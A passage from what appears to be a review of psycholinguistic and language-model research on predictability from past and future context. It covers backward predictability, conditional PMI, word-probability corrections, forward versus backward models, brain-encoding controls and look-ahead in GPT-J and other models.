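These are two ways of writing one fitted model. If a word has an F of −6 and a B of −4, then R is 2. The first version gives −177.0 + 130.3 and the second gives 18.5 − 65.2, both of which equal −46.7 milliseconds. Upadhye and Futrell report that the two versions explain durations equally well.

They also tried ordinary PMI between the word and its future, which is B minus the log of the word's overall frequency. That gives a third way of writing the model, and this time the coefficient for frequency changes.

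| Coefficient | Backward predictability | Relative backward predictability | PMI with the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | −23.676 | −23.676 | −56.252 |
| Past context | 29.501 | −3.075 | 29.501 |
| Future context | −32.576 | −32.576 | −32.576 |

The effect of frequency more than doubles between the second and third columns, though every predicted duration stays the same. Each coefficient is the effect of changing one quantity while holding the others in its column fixed, so neither 29.5 nor −3.1 is the effect of past context in general. The first applies when comparing words that are equally predictable from their future but differ in how predictable they are from their past, and the second when comparing words for which both log probabilities differ by the same amount.

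Upadhye and Futrell prefer the relative measure because it correlates less with forward predictability and should give more stable coefficients. The standard error for the past does fall, from 0.39 to 0.11. But even in the first version the coefficient is about 75 standard errors from zero, so chance variation is a poor explanation for its positive sign. (The regression allows for differences between speakers but not for the repeated use of the same words, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.)

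The relative measure doesn't always give the expected sign either. When Upadhye and Futrell let the effects differ between content words, such as nouns and verbs, and function words, such as "the" and "of", the coefficient for the past was positive (2.8) for function words. They advise caution about this result because a simpler model gave a negative value. The coefficient for the past was also positive (2.9) when they replaced the language model with smoothed counts of word pairs, while the coefficient for the future was −4.9. Rewriting that model in relative terms would give −2.0 for the past.

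### Conditional PMI

Upadhye and Futrell's main proposal does more than rewrite the same regression. Backward predictability ignores what the speaker has already said, so it can't show how much the future adds to the past. Conditional PMI compares the word's probability given both contexts with its probability given the past alone:

conditional PMI = log P(word | past and future) − log P(word | past)

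Their main example is "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail". Many verbs could follow "It's not against the law to". If the rest of the sentence raises the probability of "send" from 0.01 to 0.2 (invented figures), the word's conditional PMI is log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits.

In "I went to the post office to send packages through the mail", the words after "send" predict it well by themselves, so its backward predictability is high. But the words before it already make it likely. If the later words raise its probability only from 0.5 to 0.8, conditional PMI is about 0.7 bits. It can also be negative. In "She poured the gin into her laptop", the opening words suggest a drink, and "into her laptop" makes "gin" less likely than the opening words alone did.

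Conditional PMI credits the past context with all the information that the past and future contexts share. In the post office sentence, either context alone would make "send" likely, so an analysis that started from the future would show that the past adds little. Starting from the past is reasonable because speakers and readers both encounter it first, but it is still a choice about how to divide shared information, which regression cannot settle.

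In the study of word durations, Upadhye and Futrell compared the measures by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the observed data more probable. Relative backward predictability raised log-likelihood by 3,363 and conditional PMI raised it by 1,857. Adding conditional PMI to a model that already contained relative backward predictability raised it by a further 122. The two measures are therefore not redundant, but much of backward predictability's usefulness here is not specific to the information that the following words add.

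The effects of past and future context were easier to distinguish in speech errors. Upadhye and Futrell collected 773 cases in which a speaker said a wrong word and replaced it, as in "if people start becoming having chronic illness". They modelled which of about 14,000 words the speaker had mistakenly said. A word was more likely to be the error if it fitted the preceding words, and less likely if the following words favoured it. Conditional PMI predicted the errors better than relative backward predictability, which added nothing useful once conditional PMI was in the model.

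Past and future context have opposite effects on these errors, whereas high predictability from either was expected to shorten a word. Their effects are therefore easier to tell apart in speech errors than in word durations. The correction also shows roughly what the speaker meant to say, which reading times don't.

Even conditional PMI has no direction of its own. By Bayes' rule, it also equals

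log P(future | past and word) − log P(future | past)

which is how much the word helps to predict what follows. A planned ending such as "through the mail" may have led the speaker to choose "send", or choosing "send" may have made that ending easier to produce. The number is the same in both cases. An autoregressive model that has just received "send" has no access to "through the mail", so for such a model only the second description could apply at that point.

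### Tokens and spaces

Measurement errors add to these difficulties. Upadhye and Futrell gave their model a vocabulary of whole words, but most studies take probabilities from models that divide some words into several tokens. Pimentel and Meister (2024) show in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that adding up the surprisals of those tokens doesn't quite give the surprisal of the word.

In the GPT models and Pythia, the space between two words belongs to the token that starts the second one. After the token for "walk", the word may therefore be complete, or the next token may add an ending that makes it a longer word. The usual calculation gives the complete word "walk" all of the token's probability, including the part that belongs to longer words, so the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than 1.

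Pimentel and Meister correct the token probability with a ratio:

P(word) = P(tokens) × P(new word starts after the word) / P(new word starts before the word)

Suppose the token for "walk" has a probability of 0.04 after "take a". The chance that a new word starts is 0.98 after "take a" and 0.9 after "take a walk". The corrected probability is 0.04 × 0.9 / 0.98, or about 0.037, and the surprisal rises by 0.12 bits. If the chance that a new word starts after "take a walk" were only 0.3, the surprisal would rise by about 1.7 bits.

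The uncorrected method counts the probability that the word ends after "walk" as part of the next word's probability, because the next word's first token contains the space. Part of each word's surprisal therefore belongs to the word before it. This error is a particular problem when comparing forward and backward effects, because the comparison depends on assigning information to the right one of two neighbouring words.

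Pimentel and Meister found the error in many recent studies, including the large analysis of reading times by Shain and colleagues. They corrected it in two earlier analyses, one of sentence comprehension and one of word length and efficient communication. The measured values changed significantly, but the original conclusions held. Riccio and Maturo also report that their main result, pooled across eight sets of reading data, holds after the correction. Small effects of BTP might be less robust, since researchers look for them after removing most of what forward probability explains.

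### Sparse counts and plausibility

Counts avoid the problem with tokens but are unreliable for rare pairs. If a pair occurs once per million words on average, about 37% of million-word samples will not contain it and about 26% will contain it at least twice. A change from one occurrence to two raises both log FTP and log BTP by one bit. Sampling error in the pair count therefore makes the two measures look more alike than they are in the language. Sampling error in either word's count affects only one measure, which makes the two look more different.

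Language models can fill such gaps. In Upadhye and Futrell's data, their model's probabilities predicted word durations considerably better than smoothed counts of word pairs did. They caution that counts may do better with a different corpus, model or set of control variables, and cite another study in which a word's predictability from a small window of words best explained shortened pronunciation.

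Plausibility also affects both directions. "Lunar calendar" is a common phrase partly because lunar calendars exist, and a reader who had never seen the phrase might still find it easier than "lunar coverage". Kapteijns and Hintz did not include plausibility as a control, so some of their transitional-probability effects could reflect how sensible the word combinations were. Plausibility affects log FTP and log BTP through the PMI they share, so it could produce an apparent effect of word statistics. But if the analysis held both word frequencies constant, plausibility alone could not make one direction appear to matter more than the other.

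### Reading times attached to the wrong word

The reading times can also contain errors. In *The Natural Stories corpus*, Futrell, Gibson and colleagues (2021) released ten stories with self-paced reading times that are widely used to test surprisal. In November 2020, they corrected the third story, where the times after word 230 were misaligned with the text by one position. In October 2021, they removed the times for a blank that participants had seen at position 231.

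Misaligning words and reading times by one position does not necessarily make surprisal fit worse. If the files pair each word with the time for the following word, a word's spillover effect appears on the word itself, and surprisal may even fit better than it should. If they pair each word with the time for the preceding word, the predictors for preceding words that most analyses include may absorb some of the error.

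BTP would be especially sensitive to an error in that second direction. The time listed for "walk" would be the time spent on "a". People read common words quickly, and log BTP contains the log frequency of "a", so in a regression, high BTP could appear to speed up reading of "walk" only because "a" is a common word. A researcher who used the earlier release would need to repeat the analysis with the corrected times before attributing such an effect to integration.

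## Does matching a statistic show how a system works?

Researchers have no independent record of a reader's mental processes, so they cannot easily check what they infer about those processes from word statistics, but they can check the same kind of inference on systems whose workings they already know. For example, a model that reads only from left to right never computes from right to left, and a sound recording never predicts anything. If such systems match the same statistics as readers, or produce the patterns that researchers treat as signs of prediction, neither result alone is evidence of a process.

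### One text, two directions

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text into one factor for each word. For "take a walk", the calculation can start from either end:

P(take a walk) = P(take) × P(a | take) × P(walk | take a)

P(take a walk) = P(walk) × P(a | walk) × P(take | a walk)

In the second line, each word's probability depends on the words after it. The total is the same in either direction. With the invented counts for "a walk", the pair's probability is 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004 going forwards and 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.00004 going backwards, or 40 occurrences in a million words.

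Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that this holds for a text of any length and for any order of its words. Each factor is the probability of all the words included so far, divided by the probability of the same words without the newest one. Each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator. For the backward order:

P(walk) × [P(a walk) / P(walk)] × [P(take a walk) / P(a walk)] = P(take a walk)

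Only the probability of the whole text remains, whatever the order.

A model that works only from left to right therefore implies a backward probability for every word. To find the probability of "take" given that "a walk" follows, a researcher could run the model on "take a walk", "make a walk" and so on through every possible first word, then divide the probability of "take a walk" by the total. The model itself never does this, and no step in it runs from "walk" back to "take". (Luo and colleagues trained separate models for each direction because recovering such probabilities for a large collection of text would take too much computation.)

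The totals are equal, but the surprisals of individual words usually differ. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 products of two numbers from 1 to 9, written in the form "3 × 4 = 12". A perfect model would give the digits these surprisals, converted here to bits:

| Digit | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
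| 3 | 3.170 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.170 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.585 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.755 |
| Total | 6.340 | 6.340 |

Predicting a multiplication of two digits from 1 to 9 from left to right means guessing each factor from nine options, after which the answer follows. If the answer is 12 and the equation is predicted from right to left, the final 2 leaves 12 of the 81 possible factor pairs, and the 1 before it leaves four. Those four pairs have different second factors, so the second factor determines the first.

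A word-by-word comparison can distinguish forward surprisal from backward surprisal, but it compares statistics, not computations. A left-to-right model's surprisal will usually correlate with backward transitional probability (BTP), because BTP and forward transitional probability (FTP) both depend on the association between the two words. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the model works backwards.

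### Models trained from right to left

The proof describes a perfect model of the text. To see how closely real models come to it, Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 20 years of neuroscience publications. Nine read the text forwards, nine read it backwards, and nine read it in a shuffled order that was the same for every passage. Each group had three models of each of three sizes. All 27 used the same passages, divided into tokens in the same way.

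Luo and colleagues then compared the models' perplexity on 9,413 new passages. Perplexity is based on average surprisal, and a lower value means a better fit. A passage that averages 3 bits of surprisal per token has a perplexity of 2³, or 8.

| Parameters | Correlation, forward and backward | Correlation, forward and shuffled | Gap, forward and backward | Gap, forward and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
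| 124 million | 0.995 | 0.889 | 0.19 | 2.38 |
| 355 million | 0.995 | 0.930 | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| 774 million | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.67 | 2.15 |

The gaps are in standard deviations and favour the forward models throughout. Forward and backward models had high perplexity on almost exactly the same passages, although the backward models received each sentence's last word first. Perplexity over a passage therefore gives almost no information about the direction in which a model processes text.

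The hidden states differed more. Luo and colleagues compared how each model's hidden states arranged the tokens of a passage relative to one another, and found that forward and backward models became less similar in later layers. Some difference is unavoidable because a forward model's hidden state at "walk" reflects the words before it and a backward model's reflects the words after it.

A right-to-left model also reverses the usual reading of FTP and BTP. It receives "walk" first, then gives a probability to each word that might precede it. With one word of context, its probability for "a" is the BTP of the pair, so BTP measures prediction in this model. By the same reasoning that links BTP to integration in readers, FTP would measure how well "a" fits with "walk" once "a" has arrived. Neither probability contains the order in which a system receives the words, so a researcher has to know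 that order before linking either one to prediction or integration.

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) had earlier gone further in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, reversing the individual letters so that "walk" became "klaw". They tested their models on BrainBench, a set of 200 neuroscience abstracts, each paired with a version in which experts had changed the result. A model's answer was whichever version had the lower perplexity. The models trained on reversed text were slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than those trained on forward text, and the largest did better than human neuroscientists. Luo, Ramscar and Love concluded that transformers can learn patterns from almost any structured input, and that success with language is therefore poor evidence of human-like mechanisms.

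The experiment used only three model sizes in each direction, so it could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. But the reversed models did well, and the conclusion depends only on that.

In the same experiment, forward models seemed to judge the difficulty of abstracts more like human experts than reversed models did. Their judgements correlated with the experts' at 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the reversed models. The 2025 study corrected the comparison by dividing the text into the same tokens for both directions and putting a start marker before every passage. Without that marker, the forward calculation omits the probability of the first token and the backward calculation omits that of the last, so the two don't cover the same text. After these corrections, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.10, and the difference was not significant. The original set-up had probably produced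 the apparent link between reading direction and human judgement.

### The forward advantage

Forward models still did slightly better in Luo and colleagues' corrected experiment. This agrees with the main finding of Papadopoulos and colleagues, who trained the same GPT-2 architecture in both directions on web text in eight languages. The forward model had the lower average surprisal in every language. At 405 million parameters, the backward model's average surprisal was 0.76% higher in English, or about 0.03 bits per token, and 2.65% higher in French, or about 0.11 bits.

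Luo and colleagues criticise Papadopoulos and colleagues for retraining the tokeniser on reversed text, which changes the sequences being compared. But Papadopoulos and colleagues retrained it only as a check, on Greek, and found that it made no difference, so the criticism does little to weaken their main result.

The advantage of predicting forwards grew as Papadopoulos and colleagues lengthened the context from 16 tokens to 512. It also mostly grew with the size of the model, and the smallest English model, with about 5 million parameters, did 0.33% better backwards. They argue that there should be virtually no advantage with a context of two tokens, because a model then only has to learn how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in either direction. FTP and BTP are statistics of such pairs, so they leave out the longer contexts in which performance differs between the two directions.

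Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the advantage to computations that are easier to do than to undo. They trained models on strings that contained two prime numbers followed by their product. Each half of the string determines the other, but multiplying is easy and factoring a large number is hard. An ideal model would need about 25 bits per string in either direction, but the forward model needed 32 and the backward model more than 43. They suggest that languages may have evolved so that later words are relatively easy to work out from earlier ones, which is plausible but speculative.

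Luo and colleagues instead suggest attention as the explanation. Both their forward and backward models attended disproportionately to the nearest and most distant tokens, and this pattern could help one direction more than the other. Attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Papadopoulos and colleagues also found a smaller forward advantage in most of the recurrent networks they trained, which don't use a transformer's attention.

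On either explanation, the advantage reflects how hard a text is to learn in each direction. A backward model also predicts at every step, only slightly less successfully, so the advantage doesn't make forward models more predictive in the relevant sense.

### Why most trained models resemble FTP

We should expect a correlation with FTP from almost any model that has learned to predict text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the probabilities from 1,418 model snapshots with n-gram probabilities from the text each model had trained on. The snapshots came from different stages of training, and the models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters.

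The models went through the same phases. Their output first came to resemble word frequency, then bigram probability (which is FTP), then the probability of a word given two preceding words, and so on up to four. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in larger models.

The phases also appeared in models that are not transformers. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV keep a running summary of the text, whereas a transformer's attention accesses each earlier position separately. Even so, the correlation between the models' log probabilities was at least 0.93 from the 80th training step onwards. We therefore cannot tell from a match with FTP which of these designs produced the output, or whether the model contains the circuits for bigram prediction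 that researchers have found in some transformers.

Word frequency, five-word n-gram probability and a word's similarity in meaning to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log probabilities. This share peaked early in training, when frequency had its strongest effect. It then fell, but after the first training steps it never dropped below 50% for any model. Evidence of anything beyond these simple statistics has to come from the remaining variation.

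The analysis has a further consequence for BTP. Throughout training, models gave common words more probability than the five-word n-grams alone would suggest. Suppose that a model's output for "walk" after "a" follows FTP with a small extra weight for frequency:

log FTP + 0.1 × log P(walk)

The link between the two transitional probabilities means that log P(walk) equals log FTP − log BTP + log P(a). Substituting this gives

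1.1 × log FTP − 0.1 × log BTP + 0.1 × log P(a)

A regression that included FTP, BTP and the frequency of the first word would therefore show an effect of BTP, although the model used only FTP and the frequency of "walk". The effect would appear in the model's output at "a", before the model receives "walk" and has anything to integrate. In a test that controls for surprisal, BTP would seem to capture some hidden part of prediction. Including the frequency of the second word instead of the first would prevent this error, but the BTP coefficient would then reflect the frequency of the first word, as in the reading studies.

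### Brain signals before a word

A statistical match can appear even in systems that cannot predict, as a dispute in neuroscience shows. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein and colleagues looked for prediction by recording brain activity before each word began. If listeners activate a word in advance, these recordings should already contain a trace of it.

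Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues represented each word by its GloVe vector, a fixed list of numbers derived from which words tend to occur together. They then fitted an encoding model, a regression that predicts the activity at each electrode from the word's vector, and repeated this for many moments before and after the word began. For words left out of the fitting, the model predicted brain activity better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began.

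Goldstein and colleagues saw that relations between neighbouring words could produce such a result, and tried to rule this out. They replaced the GloVe vectors with arbitrary ones, giving each word its own random numbers so that related words no longer had similar vectors. They removed word pairs that occurred more than once. They also showed that adding the coming word's vector to the previous word's improved the predictions. The signal before onset remained in each check.

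Goldstein and colleagues also used words that GPT-2 had guessed wrongly. Before such a word began, the vector for GPT-2's guess predicted the brain activity well. After it began, the activity matched the word that people actually heard. The researchers took this as strong evidence that listeners had been predicting.

*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The word "Holmes" is a good clue that the previous word was "Sherlock". Just before "Holmes" begins, the brain is still responding to "Sherlock". A regression that receives the vector for "Holmes" can learn to predict that response even if the listener has not predicted "Holmes".

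Suppose a feature of the next word has a correlation of 0.3 with a feature of the current word, which has a correlation of 0.2 with brain activity. If nothing else connects the next word to that activity, the expected correlation between the next word's feature and the activity is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Even a correlation that small can easily be statistically significant in a long recording.

Schönmann and colleagues first repeated the original analysis on two sets of magnetoencephalography recordings, one from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories and one from 27 people who had listened to four shorter stories. In both sets, the coming word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began. In the Sherlock Holmes recordings, these predictions were also better for words that GPT-2 had ranked as most likely, by between 17% and 46% depending on the listener.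 Researchers had treated both results as hallmarks of prediction.

They then ran the same analysis on what they call passive control systems, which carry information about the words but cannot predict. For the first, they replaced the brain activity at every moment with the vector of the word people were hearing, and tried to predict that vector from the vector of the coming word. The second was the sound of the speech, represented by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands.

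| System | Predictable from the coming word | More so when the coming word is predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, Sherlock Holmes | Yes | Yes |
| Brain, shorter stories | Yes | No |
| GloVe vectors, both sets | Yes | Yes |
| Sound, Sherlock Holmes | Yes | Yes |
| Sound, shorter stories | Yes | No |

In both sets, the brain results followed the same pattern as the sound. The shorter stories used computer-generated speech, which has fewer of the cues that run from one word into the next. For these stories, the second hallmark was missing from both the brain results and the sound, and Schönmann and colleagues take this as support for their explanation. However, the Sherlock Holmes set also had more than ten times as much data per person, which could account for part of the difference between the sets.

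The earlier checks did not solve the problem. After Schönmann and colleagues removed repeated word pairs, arbitrary vectors still predicted the sound of the preceding speech. They also tried a stronger correction, residualisation, which subtracts from each word's vector whatever a linear regression can predict from the previous word's vector. The corrected vectors no longer predicted earlier vectors, but they still predicted earlier sounds.

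This happens because the corrected vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word. A regression can therefore learn from other examples what speech before "Holmes" usually sounds like, without using anything the correction removed. The correction changes only the vectors, so the sound or brain activity that the regression predicts still reflects the order of words in the language.

Schönmann and colleagues found the same effects in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. They conclude that dependencies between words can fully explain both hallmarks. The controls show that such dependencies are enough to produce the patterns, but don't rule out that listeners were also predicting, and Schönmann and colleagues accept that there is much other evidence that people predict. They suggest that future studies use the predictability of the stimulus as a benchmark, and count a brain signal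 as evidence of prediction only if it exceeds the signal in the control. The signal in their own recordings did not, but recordings from electrodes inside the skull are cleaner and might.

The evidence from wrong guesses needs its own control. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so even a wrong guess carries information about them. The guess's vector could therefore predict the brain's response to those words even if the listener predicted nothing. A researcher could test this by trying to predict the sound of the preceding speech from the vectors of GPT-2's wrong guesses. If the vectors predicted the sound as well as they predict the brain's response, the result would be much weaker evidence that listeners predict upcoming words.

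*Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) raises a different objection. The signal before onset remained after a procedure that removed correlations between neighbouring word vectors. But it didn't reflect the same representations that the brain used while processing the word, as one would expect if listeners had activated the word in advance. (After Schönmann and colleagues' results with sound, survival of such a procedure is weak evidence against word dependencies.)

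Even this objection is not decisive. The language model Pythia has separate input and output tables, so its hidden state at "a" could strongly favour "walk" without resembling its hidden state after "walk" arrives. Pythia certainly predicts, but it might fail a test that requires the same representation before and after the word arrives. Such a test can detect one form of prediction, but a negative result does not rule out others.

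### What matched controls remove

Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, applied a wide range of controls to three collections of brain recordings, with features from eight language models. Besides simple properties of the speech and text, the controls included:

- random features with the same number of dimensions, since a regression with many predictors can fit noise;
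- random features that change as smoothly over time as the real ones, since slow drifts in two signals can look like a relation between them;
- real features shifted in time, so that they no longer line up with the right words;
- features from text with its words or passages shuffled, or with its context reversed.

For each combination of model, layer, dataset and language-related quantity, Jia compared the real features with whichever control did best. Only 67 of the 432 combinations passed this test.

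| Recordings | Combinations tested | Combinations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Treebank (electrodes, films) | 144 | 38 |
| Podcast ECoG (electrodes, a podcast) | 144 | 29 |
| MEG-MASC (magnetoencephalography, stories) | 144 | 0 |

The test is strict because, with several controls, one will often come out ahead by chance. The signals were also weak to begin with. Averaged over participants, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was below 0.01 in all three collections. In a larger table of individual scores, 5,541 of 11,232 were positive before Jia applied the matched controls. That is about half, roughly what scores scattered around zero would give, although Jia describes positive results as widespread.

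Jia also checked that the analysis could detect a signal by adding an artificial one to simulated brain data. The analysis detected it once it was strong enough. The method therefore doesn't fail completely, but it could still miss weak effects in real brains.

The 67 successes provide little evidence about prediction or integration, because all of them concerned either change in meaning from word to word or updating of the context, rather than surprisal or the integration of grammatical dependencies. Eighteen came from the models' embedding layer, before attention has combined a word with its context. In those cases, the brain activity may simply have reflected which words people heard.

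Jia's controls and passive control systems rule out different explanations. If real features do better than random ones, they contain information about the speech or text. If they do better than shifted ones, their timing matters. But the vector for "Holmes" could pass both tests because it contains information about "Sherlock". Detecting this requires a comparison with a passive control system, which carries the words but cannot predict.

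### Controls for a test on language models

A test of FTP and BTP inside a language model needs both kinds of control. An autoregressive model predicts, so the open question is whether a particular measurement, such as attention from "walk" to "a", reflects integration. Researchers can take the same measurement on a system they know works differently to see what else might produce the result. Some of these systems already exist, and others would be easy to build.

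| Control system | Its known workings | What the same effect there would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Table of pair counts | Outputs FTP and integrates nothing | The effect needs only pair statistics |
| Untrained transformer | Mixes words through attention but has learned nothing about them | The effect comes from the architecture or the analysis |
| Model trained on freshly shuffled words | Has learned word frequencies but not which words are neighbours | The effect comes from word frequency |
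| Model trained from right to left | Receives "walk" before "a" | BTP does not measure integration in the usual direction |
| Vectors of the preceding words | Identify those words and compute nothing | Information about the next word does not show that the model predicted it |

The choice of control depends on the measurement. A table of pair counts has no attention weights, so it can be compared with a trained model only on output. An untrained transformer can also be compared on attention. Luo and colleagues found that a model spreads its attention almost evenly over the available tokens before training. If BTP predicted attention to the previous word as well in an untrained model as in a trained one, learning could not be the reason.

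The right-to-left model allows the sharpest prediction. Suppose that BTP predicts some change in a left-to-right model's hidden state at "walk", beyond what FTP predicts. If integration explains this, FTP should predict the corresponding change at "a" in a right-to-left model, beyond what BTP predicts. If BTP instead has the same effect in both models, it cannot be measuring how well a new word fits the words the model has already read. Luo and colleagues trained their models on the same passages and tokens and released the weights, so researchers could run this comparison without training new models.

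However, an exchange of roles between BTP and FTP would not be enough to show integration, because a simple effect of the last word's frequency would produce the same exchange. In a forward model, an apparent effect of BTP may come from the previous word's frequency, as in the reading studies. In a backward model, the word received just before "a" is "walk", so an apparent effect of FTP may come from the frequency of "walk". The comparison therefore also needs a model trained on shuffled words. Each passage has to be shuffled anew, because the single fixed order that Luo and colleagues used leaves regular relations between words for a model to learn.

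The vectors of the preceding words matter most when a researcher trains a decoder to read an upcoming word from a hidden state. The hidden state at "Sherlock" identifies "Sherlock", and a decoder could learn by itself that "Holmes" usually follows. Schönmann and colleagues warn that more powerful decoders may make this problem worse, because they can exploit subtler relations. The researcher should therefore also test a decoder that receives only the preceding words' vectors, and credit the model only with the improvement from using the hidden state.

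A null result also needs a control. A researcher could adapt Jia's use of an artificial signal by adding a small effect of known size to the recorded changes in hidden states, once in proportion to log BTP and once in proportion to the log frequency of the first word. If the regression produced the same result both times, it could not distinguish integration from frequency in the real data either.

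## What tests inside language models have found

An autoregressive language model uses the same layers to integrate each word with its context and to predict the next token. Since it always does both, asking which one it does tells us little.

The answers to more specific questions vary between models and texts. For example, a hidden state might contain information about only the next token or about several later ones, and the output might depend on the whole context or mostly on the last few words. Researchers can also remove parameters or change hidden states to see which parts of a model affect its predictions.

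### Reading later words from one hidden state

A language model has to give probabilities only for the next token. If its hidden state also contains information about the token after that, the state shows look-ahead. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested for this in GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York", so they tested whether the hidden state at "in" already contained information about "York".

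The researchers fitted linear maps that use this hidden state to estimate either the model's final-layer state at the next position or the token it will produce there. They also transplanted the hidden state from "in" in the original text into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", where it replaced the hidden state at the last word. If GPT-J then produces "New York", the information must have come from the transplanted state, because nothing in the prompt suggests New York. In another version, they trained a prompt of ten artificial vectors to bring out as much of this information as possible.

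The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each method's top guess matched GPT-J's own, at the method's best layer.

| Method | Next token | One token later | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Transplant, ordinary prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to the final state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

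For the token after the next one, the trained prompt's accuracy was 48.4%, more than double the 20.1% that Pal and colleagues obtained from bigram counts. However, the transplant methods also give the model the tokens in between, so it already has "New" as input when it has to produce "York". This probably explains why their accuracy doesn't fall steadily with distance. The linear maps receive only the hidden state, so their 29.2% is a cleaner estimate of look-ahead, and their accuracy does fall with distance.

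The figures also come from favourable cases, because Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. When GPT-J had given that token a probability below 30%, the trained prompt recovered the token after it in 26% of cases, compared with 95% when the probability was above 90%. Look-ahead may therefore be weak in most ordinary text, where the context constrains the next word only weakly or moderately.

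With the trained prompt, information about the next token was easiest to recover at the last layer, but information about the token after that was easiest to recover in the middle layers. A researcher who decoded only the last layer could miss much of the information about the later token.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" can test look-ahead because it depends on the sound of the following word. People and language models both have to choose the article before they produce that word. Suppose the next word after "the boy went outside to fly" is either "a" or "an", and the word after that has a 90% chance of starting with a consonant sound. A well-calibrated model should give "a" nine times the probability of "an".

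DeLong and colleagues (2005) used the same fact to test prediction in readers. They recorded brain responses to sentences that ended in "a kite" or "an airplane". The two articles mean the same thing, so "an" should be no harder to integrate than "a". Yet "an" produced a larger N400 when readers were likely to expect "kite", and the response varied with the article's cloze probability. This suggested readers had activated the sound of "kite" before seeing it.

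A later replication attempt across nine laboratories found the expected effect at the nouns but no reliable effect at the articles. DeLong and colleagues disputed its methods, and later analyses differ on whether a small effect exists. A missing effect would not rule out prediction, because a reader who expects "kite" can still expect it after "an", as in "an old kite".

In a language model, researchers can examine the hidden state before the article instead of inferring the expectation from a response to it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, did this with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. (Allomorphs are forms of the same word or ending, such as "a" and "an".)

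The first test was whether the models' embedding matrices encode a token's initial sound. A simple classifier learned to separate tokens that start with a vowel sound from those that start with a consonant sound, using only tokens whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". On exceptions such as "hour" and "university", it classified 41 of 41 correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma, so the embeddings contain information about sound that the first letter does not give.

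The classifier's decision depends on a single direction in embedding space. Kim and Lee created 500 artificial tokens and varied each one only along this direction. They put each token into a Chinese sentence and asked the model to translate the sentence into English. As the token moved towards the vowel side, the model's preference shifted from "a" to "an". The model could not have memorised the article for an invented token, so it had learned something general about sound.

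Kim and Lee tested for look-ahead by adapting the linear map from *Future Lens*. For "to fly a kite", the map uses the hidden state at "fly" to estimate the final state at "a", from which the model predicts "kite". They counted how often the actual word was among the top five tokens decoded from this estimate, and repeated the test with random words in place of the article for comparison. They then changed the state at "fly" along the direction for vowel sounds and recorded how often the model's choice of article flipped.

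| Model | Actual word in the top five | Same test at random words | Choices flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 1–3 billion parameters | About 90% | Much lower | 84–90% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| French model, 7 billion parameters | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Italian model, 7 billion parameters | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

The percentages for the smaller models are peaks, all from late layers. The French model had to choose between "l'" and the full forms "le" and "la", and the Italian one between "un" and "uno".

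Kim and Lee kept only cases in which the model's top guesses for both the article and the next word were correct, so the 90% applies only to highly predictable phrases. The comparison cases had to meet the same condition, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than the 90% itself. But the gap may partly reflect how little information an article adds. "A" barely changes what a model can predict after "to fly", while a random content word might change it a great deal. Comparing "a" and "an" with "the", which can precede any sound, would show whether the look-ahead is specific to choosing between "a" and "an".

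The flipped choices show that the direction affects the output, but they don't establish that the model uses a forecast of the noun to choose the article. Kim and Lee found the direction by running the linear map backwards. The map was trained on examples in which states that favoured "an" came before vowel sounds. It may have linked the model's tendency to output "an" to the vowel direction, in which case running it backwards would recover that tendency. Changing the state would then flip the article without involving "kite". A stronger test would insert a forecast of a particular word, such as "airplane", at an earlier layer and check whether the article changed.

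The model result doesn't settle the dispute about people either. Training rewards a model for choosing the right article, which directly encourages it to learn what sound comes next, whereas participants in the reading experiments only had to understand an article that someone else had chosen.

### Preparing for later words, or leaving useful traces

A hidden state might contain information about a later word because the model is preparing for that word, or because the information helps it predict the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the first possibility pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs. The choice between "a" and "an" shows how breadcrumbs can arise. Information about "kite" helps the model choose "a" as the next word, so training would favour that information even if it had no later use.

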